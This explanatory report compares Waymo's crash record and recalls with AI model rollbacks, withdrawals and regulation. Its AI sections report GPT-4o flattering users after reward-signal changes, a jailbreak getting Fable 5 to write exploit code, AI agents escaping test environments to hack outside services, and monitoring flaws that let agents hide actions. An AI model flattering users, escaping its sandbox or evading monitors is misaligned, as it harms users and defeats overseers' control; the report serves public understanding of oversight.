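Only Waymo publishes enough mileage to compare its cars properly with human drivers. Its latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026. Waymo takes its human benchmark from police-reported crashes on the same kinds of road in the same counties and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Its researchers last published this method in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025, when the total was 56.7 million miles.

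*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a paper submitted to a journal, is an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. It covers about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Robotaxi companies had to report scrapes that most drivers would ignore, so the researchers read the crash narratives and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted every "maybe" as a yes, which raised Waymo's crash count.

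| Study | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% fewer |
| Waymo | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% fewer |
| Waymo | Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues | Crash worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer | 60% to 75% fewer |
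| Teoh and colleagues | Nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% fewer | 68% to 89% fewer |

The intervals in Waymo's rows are rough calculations from its crash counts and don't include uncertainty in the human rate. The serious-injury result is based on three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied by city. Teoh and colleagues found that its cars had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and slightly more in Austin, where the researchers had little data. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), David Harkey, the institute's president, said the cars were safer "on a limited scale".

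Other drivers seem to cause most of the serious crashes that involve Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an air bag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in just four the reviewers found the fault mixed or unclear. But the companies write the crash reports, and their wording can mislead a reader. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify crashes from several companies' written accounts. The recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car was the striking vehicle in 26 of the crashes, but the model identified only seven of these. Even by the contact data, self-driving cars hit another vehicle from behind only about 12 times for every 100 times one hit them, whereas for human drivers the two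 numbers are equal.

### Does the record cover deaths?

Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to support a conclusion about deaths, as the company acknowledges. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports a calculation by Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley. Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. That is one fatal crash per 64 million miles, which looks worse than the American average of one death per 80 million.

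The comparison is unfair to Waymo. When two cars collide and somebody dies, the national figure counts that death once against the miles of all vehicles, while Raifman's calculation counts it in full against Waymo's miles alone. Teoh and colleagues counted each driver involved in a fatal crash, which gives one per 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 2.8 such crashes in 127 million miles, compared with Waymo's two. Neither calculation is strong evidence, because two crashes are consistent with a true rate for Waymo anywhere from a tenth of the human rate to two and a half times it.

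Phil Koopman thinks a clear comparison with human drivers will need around two billion miles. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would take more than eight years to reach that total, or less if its fleet keeps growing.

### What the benchmark leaves out

About half of the Waymo cars in the police-reportable crashes were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between self-driving and human crashes. Waymo replies that its air bags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an air bag deployment have fallen as much as injuries. That is a good answer, but the 82% still doesn't measure a passenger's own safety.

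Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

The scope of the comparison is a bigger problem for decisions about suspensions. It covers only surface streets, and only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, although that car was not cleared for freeways. It stopped in the right lane just past the entrance ramp. An SUV going around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, according to Understanding AI. Waymo's comparison excludes that crash because it happened on a freeway and nothing touched the Waymo. Waymo's safety record on city streets is therefore not an argument against California's freeway restriction.

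### An invented example

Suppose a robotaxi fleet has a fault that makes its cars drive into freeway roadworks. All the numbers are invented. In the months engineers need to fix it, the fleet would normally drive 100 million miles, 10 million of them on freeways. Its cars have 0.8 injury crashes per million miles from ordinary causes, or 80 in total, and the fault would add 30 more on freeways. The table shows the injury crashes that would result from each of three decisions, depending on what replaces the robotaxi trips.

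| Replacement, with injury crashes per million miles | Keep driving | Suspend the whole fleet | Ban it from freeways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drivers (3) | 110 | 300 | 102 |
| Careful professional drivers (1) | 110 | 100 | 82 |
| Trains, or no trip at all (0) | 110 | 0 | 72 |

If average drivers take over, a full suspension nearly triples the number of injury crashes, so its critics are right. But the freeway ban leads to fewer injury crashes than leaving the whole fleet in service, because the faulty robotaxis have 38 injury crashes on freeways, where human drivers would have 30. A regulator therefore needs to know the fleet's crash rate in the places where it might ban the fleet, which can't be seen from an overall average.

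If the fault caused 20 crashes instead of 30, the robotaxis would have 28 freeway crashes, and a ban would slightly increase the total number of crashes. A regulator might still impose it, because the victims of the fault would mostly be road workers, who get nothing in return for the extra danger.

If Waymo's cars were withdrawn, many passengers would take an Uber or a taxi instead, but Waymo says no public data are good enough to compare its cars with those drivers. Its benchmark is an average that includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone, and most professional drivers presumably do better. An insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re suggests that newer cars alone would not make human drivers as safe as Waymo's cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers of recent models.

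A less favorable report, by Impact NYC, concluded that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet but a much higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Andrew Miller (2026), who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, argues that this is wrong. Waymo has had so few serious crashes that one or two more would substantially change any such comparison.

Robotaxis may also create trips that nobody would otherwise have made by car. Zipper calculates that if self-driving cars were 20% safer and total driving rose by 30%, crashes would increase by 4%. Waymo answers that driving would have to grow by over 80% to cancel out its benefit. For trips that people would have made by car anyway, Waymo's figure is too low, because cars with 82% fewer injury crashes could drive more than five times as far before they caused as many. But when a passenger would otherwise have taken the subway,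 which has hardly any danger, almost any robotaxi crash adds to the total.

### Why a good average may not be enough

Waymo's cars have had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the benchmark. Children getting off a school bus, road crews and firefighters at an emergency scene are a tiny share of pedestrians. A car could become much more dangerous to them without visibly changing the average, especially if its failures have so far ended in near misses, which the average doesn't count.

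Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but many robotaxis can make the same mistake at once. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights on December 20, 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at the same time and jammed major intersections. A city can cope with one stalled taxi much more easily than with dozens on ambulance routes. The crash rate on ordinary days is a poor guide to how much harm such a failure could do.

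The average also includes miles driven on older software. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, while Waymo pools its releases because splitting up the miles weakens the statistics. That is becoming less of a problem for a fleet this large. If a new release drove about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash, Waymo could say with 95% confidence that its rate of such crashes was below the human rate. At four million miles a week, that would take less than a month. This test still wouldn't reveal a fault that has not yet caused a crash.

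Under defect law, a product that is beneficial overall can still have a defect if it poses a particular risk that is unreasonable. Air bags save many lives, but NHTSA still ordered the inflator recall of 2026. Waymo accepts this distinction and says its crash comparison is not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. The word "unreasonable" leaves some room for weighing costs and benefits, but that often favors acting, since a company can hardly defend a risk it could remove cheaply. A recall also need not take the cars off the road, so the argument that they are safer on average is a weak objection to a recall and applies mainly to full suspensions.

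In 2025, when Waymo's Field Safety Committee ordered the school-bus fix, it also began to analyze the "comparative safety risk" of the behavior. Waymo believed that its cars by then did better than human drivers around buses. Its Safety Board reviewed the human violation rates and still chose a recall, so it evidently did not think that beating human drivers was enough to avoid one. In the recall report published by NHTSA, Waymo describes the danger as an increased risk of collision "relative to remaining stationary", which compares the car with what it should have done rather than with a typical driver.

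The recall required little of Waymo, since the fix was already installed. Stopping during school hours, as the Austin district had asked, would have disrupted its service much more. Waymo's refusal may have been defensible on safety grounds, because human drivers would have made many of those trips and some of them pass stopped school buses too. Outsiders cannot check this because the recall report does not include the rates that the board reviewed.

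## What happened when AI companies rolled back or withdrew models?

AI chatbot developers have also had to choose between patching a faulty product while people keep using it and withdrawing it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

### An update that flattered people

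The updated model was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised almost any idea and sometimes supported delusions. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also fueled people's anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this behavior could endanger their mental health.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update |
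| Friday, April 25 | Finished the release |
| Sunday, April 27 | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its system prompt late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | Began returning ChatGPT to the previous version |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Completed the rollback for free users, with paying users to follow that day |
| Friday, May 2 | Published a detailed account |

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives with every conversation. OpenAI could change it within hours, and changing it reduced the flattery without removing the cause. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first (The Decoder, 2025). Like Tesla in 2021, OpenAI still had an earlier version without the fault.

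OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to the last stage of training, reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, and the training system scores them using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers that score well.

The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

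To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback counts for 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.80 to 0.66. If it counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. Training then makes the model more flattering, though nobody at the company chose that.

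### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good. The small number of users given the new version in an A/B test, which compared their reactions with everyone else's, also seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release focused on deliberate misuse. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

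The only warning came from expert testers, employees who spend time talking to each new model before its release. Some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to weigh a few vague misgivings against good test results. It released the update, and later described this as "the wrong call".

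The decision is easier to criticize in hindsight. Testers may have similar doubts about many updates that turn out well, and OpenAI has not published how often this happens. But the A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the new reward signal had trained the model to win users' approval and the test largely measured approval. The fault could therefore have improved the test result.

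OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. It promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some updates first. The most important promise was to treat problems such as deception and poor reliability as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good.

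Users could see that the flattery had decreased, but they could not check whether OpenAI kept its promise about blocking releases. OpenAI's first statement had mainly blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" and compared the second, much fuller account to a good report on a computer outage. The second account, which was voluntary, unlike a recall report, still omits the test scores and the weights of the reward signals.

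The rollback removed the April update's effects, but not any sycophancy GPT-4o already had. The model remained known for a "people-pleasing communication style", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

### What did xAI change in Grok?

Elon Musk's company xAI used narrower measures when its chatbot Grok failed in public. On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies on the social network X, some praising Hitler. Around the start of 2026, people used it to make sexualized images from photographs of real women and, in some cases, children.

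| Date | Measure | Type | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 8, 2025 | Deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok's text replies on X | Feature limit | xAI |
| July 8 to 12, 2025 | Removed instructions that had encouraged offensive replies | Change to instructions | xAI |
| July 9, 2025 | Blocked some of Grok's posts in Turkey | National block | A Turkish court |
| January 9, 2026 | Limited image generation on X to paying subscribers | Feature limit | xAI |
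| January 10 and 11, 2026 | Blocked Grok | National block | Indonesia, then Malaysia |
| January 14, 2026 | Announced a bar on editing real people into revealing clothing | Feature limit | xAI |

None of these measures changed the underlying model, and xAI does not appear to have rolled it back in either case. In its July 12 apology, the company blamed outdated code that had given Grok extra instructions for 16 hours. One instruction was to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, so extremist posts could draw extremist replies.

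That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because better training might have stopped the model from praising Hitler whatever tone it was instructed to match. In May 2025, after an unauthorized edit made Grok bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, xAI had started publishing the chatbot's main instructions. Outsiders could therefore check some of the company's changes, but they could not inspect the model's training in the same way.

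Within a week of the antisemitic posts, xAI had to adjust the instructions for its new model, Grok 4, because the problem had returned in a milder form. When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 sometimes searched the web, found jokes about those posts and repeated a name that included "Hitler".

The first limit on images, in January 2026, did little to protect the people in the photographs, because subscribers could still make the images on X and others could use Grok's separate app. The restriction announced on January 14 went further, but Reuters reporters who then tested Grok could still get sexualized pictures of people they had said did not consent. Malaysia and Indonesia lifted their blocks within about three weeks, after the company gave them assurances.

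### The model that users wanted back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. This was an ordinary replacement, not a safety withdrawal, but many users were upset. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through "some of the darkest periods of my life".

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, relented the next day, telling Plus subscribers in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that they could keep using the model. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI soon restored it for all paying customers and that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, Altman admitted that the company had "underestimated" how much people valued some of the model's qualities.

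OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with 15 days' notice, 190 days after first removing it. Business and education customers could use it in their own customized chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI, and outside developers could still build it into their software. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models offered more of the warmth people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

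That share may understate how many people still relied on the model. Only paying customers could choose it by then, so if OpenAI counted all of ChatGPT's users, the share among those who could choose it was higher. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and even 0.1% of that would be half a million people.

A company that wanted to withdraw a model for safety reasons could meet the same resistance. The warmth that people missed in GPT-4o is hard to separate from the agreeableness that made the April update harmful. If OpenAI had removed GPT-4o because it was too agreeable, some of the people most at risk might have been the first to ask for it back. The April rollback was easier partly because people had used the faulty version for only a few days.

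### A withdrawal by government order

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

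Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. California's freeway ban on Waymo's cars stayed partial because Waymo can control which roads they use. An order covering some users of an AI model can turn into a full withdrawal if the company cannot identify those users.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Once jailbroken, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including some much less capable ones. If so, removing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers.

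But those were the company's own tests, and the government may have had a wider concern. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* describes a worry about who might obtain the models, and one weak jailbreak would neither confirm nor rule out that risk. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic complied, but argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases, since no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. The company had an obvious interest in making that argument, but it is a good one if the government's whole case was a single narrow jailbreak.

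Anthropic's remedy was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks dangerous requests. By Anthropic's measure, it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to an older model. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic announced no change to Fable 5 itself, so the remedy is closer to Waymo's flood limits than to a repair of Waymo's driving software.

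On June 26, the Commerce Department let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 after a 19-day absence. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government, according to DW. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported that the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

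Customers could see the models disappear and return, but they had to rely on Anthropic for the 99% figure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. This assessment is encouraging for the new safeguards, but it is hard to reconcile with an order that took effect immediately because of a weakness in the old ones. The new classifier targets one technique, and Anthropic expects people to find other jailbreaks.

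### OpenAI's two pauses in training

A company may also need to stop a model before it reaches the public. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting that work resume.

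OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), the company isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and extended its automated monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. If the monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

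OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in August. No customers depended on that run, so OpenAI could delay it without the kind of protest that followed the removal of GPT-4o.

On September 20, 33 days after OpenAI described its new safeguards, an AI agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the company's second pause in three months.

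The September incident appears to have been much less serious than the July one and may have had a different technical cause. Still, the August safeguards were supposed to keep models off the internet, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not get online. As with Waymo's cars and school buses, the repair dealt with known faults but left another way to fail.

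OpenAI resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the incident. It first had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This is a better test than replaying the original incident because it can uncover weaknesses nobody had thought of, but it cannot rule out weaknesses that only a more capable model would find.

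Developers also delayed work on other models. OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model in August because of the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In late September it withheld a version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Anthropic paused some of its training after its agents hacked other systems, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

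METR and Redwood Research, two outside organizations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several vulnerabilities. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but Reuters reported in October that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

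## Who could withdraw or patch a frontier model, and how?

When the US government made Anthropic cut off access to two models in June 2026, it used export controls, which exist mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands. No American law gives an agency a general power to recall a frontier model. The European Commission has been able to use such a power since August 2, 2026.

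### What the European Commission can order

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, separately from the products that rely on them. Its strictest duties apply to providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing a "systemic risk". Article 55 (as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute) requires these providers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay".

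The Act does not turn that phrase into a number of days. The Code of Practice does, in the version the European Commission (2025) published. Companies can sign the code voluntarily to help show that they comply with the Act. The deadline depends on what the model led to, directly or indirectly:

| What happened | First report due, after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
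| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A company must report a breach sooner than a death, presumably because a breach may still be spreading. The reporting period begins once there is reasonable suspicion that the model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must analyze the root cause and include any related pattern the company has found, such as data on near misses. NHTSA declined to collect reports of near misses for cars, and the code requires them only when they seem connected to a serious incident.

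Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers the European Commission has over a model. The Commission can demand information, evaluate the model, and then request measures. *Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets it ask a provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding.

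The Commission can fine a company that ignores its request up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101 of the EU AI Act. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The word "recall" also means more in the Act than it does for American cars, which most owners can keep driving after a recall. The Act defines recalling an AI system as getting it back from the organizations using it, taking it out of service or disabling it. Withdrawing a system means keeping it from reaching the market. These definitions cover AI systems, not models as such, but if the Commission reads Article 93 the same way, a recall would stop people from using the model.

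The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand the weights and as much access as the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers did. NHTSA has no equivalent for robotaxis. It could not easily use one, because it would have to wait for a car to encounter a flood or a school bus, while evaluators can put thousands of dangerous requests to a model in an afternoon.

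In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the evidence appears to show a breach of the Act. This power resembles the California DMV's power of immediate suspension. A company might challenge it in court because it appears in procedural rules, and Article 101 authorizes those rules only to set "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards".

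Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to reply in writing. It can reopen a closed case if the remedy proves ineffective, much as NHTSA does with a recall query. It can also reopen a case that it closed based on misleading information.

### The first investigations

Regulators seem to be starting gently. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" rather than formal powers. Fortune reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. According to PPC Land, full enforcement does not begin until August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025.

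In August 2026 the Commission sent questions to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the Act (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In October it sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their AI agents left test environments and hacked other organizations. According to Euronext, both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public.

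Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A European Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 against anyone yet.

The main legal dispute is whether the Act applies at all. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and the hacks happened during tests. Stanciuc reports that officials may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If the models were unreleased, the companies could reasonably respond that the exemption applies. But exempting a model's attacks on computers outside the companies' labs would exclude some of the most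 serious incidents so far.

### What American law allows

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, according to the text on Counsel Stack.

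The definition is narrow. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists death or bodily injury caused by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. The California State Assembly's analysis puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at over 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

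OpenAI's July 2026 incident caused no reported injuries and no damage on that scale, so whether the company had to report it to California may depend on whether its models deceived it and on what the test was designed to provoke. NHTSA's crash-reporting order has a similar gap, since a robotaxi can illegally pass a school bus without triggering a report. SB 53 partly makes up for its own gap by requiring large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. But these summaries describe risks in general and may not mention a particular incident.

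Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The legislature's original bill would also have barred a company from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a phrase close to the federal test for cars. Hochul and legislators dropped that ban from the final version.

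| Law | What developers must report | How fast | Can the government order a withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, under the code | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, from 2027 | 72 hours | No |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Nothing routinely | Not applicable | Only to stop an unfair or deceptive practice |
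| US export controls | Nothing routinely | Not applicable | Can bar access by foreign nationals |

In California and New York, the attorney general can seek civil penalties from a company that breaks the reporting rules. Neither state's law lets officials order a company to take a model down, even if its reports describe a serious danger.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) comes closest to being a federal consumer regulator for AI models. After a hearing, it can order a company to stop an unfair or deceptive practice, and it can ask a federal court for an injunction in the meantime. In a 2021 settlement, it required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had developed from users' pictures. A 2023 settlement barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance.

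Using this power against a frontier model would be harder. A case against a company that lied about its safety tests would be fairly simple. Otherwise the FTC would have to show that the model causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The last condition could be the hardest to meet for a product that hundreds of millions of people find useful. NHTSA can more easily act on one dangerous fault in a product that is beneficial overall.

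Other federal bodies have only part of the power they would need to withdraw or patch a frontier model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation can test models but cannot withdraw them. NHTSA could seek a recall of cars that used a faulty model, but it has no authority over the same model in a chatbot.

### Changing a model on a company's servers

When someone sends a message to a chatbot, the company's servers add the company's instructions, run everything through the model's weights, and may check the answer before returning it. If the model can use tools, the servers also carry out its requests to search the web or run code. The company can intervene at any of these steps without involving the user.

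*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) was among the first papers to describe this as a toolkit for emergencies. It argues that tests before release will miss some dangers, partly because users keep finding ways to make a finished model more capable. Its options range from banning a single user to destroying the model. The table covers the main ones and adds changes to the model's instructions.

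| Measure | What the company does | What remains unfixed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Sends requests to older weights | Any fault the older version shares |
| New instructions | Edits the system prompt | The tendency itself, which may return in long or unusual conversations |
| Filter | Blocks dangerous requests or answers | The model's underlying ability, and requests the filter fails to recognize |
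| Fewer tools or features | Turns off web access, code execution or customization | Harmful text, and tools that customers connect themselves |
| Limited access | Bans accounts, caps use or keeps only approved customers | Misuse by approved customers or through their stolen accounts |
| Retraining | Trains the model further to behave differently | Cases the new training did not cover, and any new fault it introduces |
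| Shutdown | Stops running the model | Copies held elsewhere, and harm already done |

New instructions are usually the fastest of these, and retraining is among the slowest because the company has to test what is effectively a new model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that retraining a model on human feedback steers it away from dangerous answers but doesn't directly remove its ability to produce them. Someone who finds the right wording may still get a dangerous answer.

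A filter that blocks 99% of attempts at a particular attack can still let a persistent attacker through. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the company may ban the account before one succeeds, but attackers also learn from each failure.

Filters also inconvenience legitimate users. If 1,000 of a billion requests are dangerous, a filter that catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest would stop 990 dangerous requests and about a million harmless ones. Staff who reviewed every block would find a real threat in only about one in a thousand. O'Brien and colleagues warn that so many false alarms can lead staff to stop treating alerts as emergencies.

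A company can shut down a model to different degrees, by taking it off the market, cutting power to the servers that run it, or deleting it. It can also commit not to bring the model back until an independent reviewer approves. Waymo made no such commitment before returning to freeways in the summer of 2026, and California later imposed a similar condition on the company.

### Customers, hosts and half-finished tasks

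Many businesses build software on a fixed version of a model, because an update could change its answers and break their product. A developer that rolls back the model in its own chatbot does not necessarily change these fixed versions. If a fixed version has the same fault, the developer has to retire it or move customers to another version, and some of the customers' software may stop working.

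Withdrawing a model is harder once other products depend on it. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been available long enough for many products to depend on it. They recommend that developers include the right to restrict a model in their contracts and agree with customers in safety-critical fields on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or a person. Contracts that promise a minimum amount of service should make an exception for emergencies, because otherwise a company could be under pressure to restore a dangerous model too early.

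A cloud company that runs the model for its own customers may have a copy of the weights, so the model could remain available through that company after the developer announces a withdrawal. The 2023 proposal would require such partners by contract to follow the developer's decisions.

Withdrawing a model can also interrupt an agent in the middle of a task. If a developer shuts the model down while an agent is moving a hospital's appointment records to a new database and deleting the old entries as it goes, the records will be split between two systems. An earlier model could take over, but it might misread the plan or repeat steps. If the fault that prompted the shutdown doesn't affect database work, it may be safer to let the agent finish under supervision.

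If the agent itself is dangerous, the developer should stop it at once. Programs the agent started may keep running after the model stops, and any password it copied still works. Somebody also has to stop those programs and cancel the agent's access, sometimes on computers that belong to other organizations.

### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Anyone can download the trained weights of an open-weight model and run them. Once someone has a copy, the developer can't edit its instructions, filter its answers or turn it off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams excluded these models from their plan because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable".

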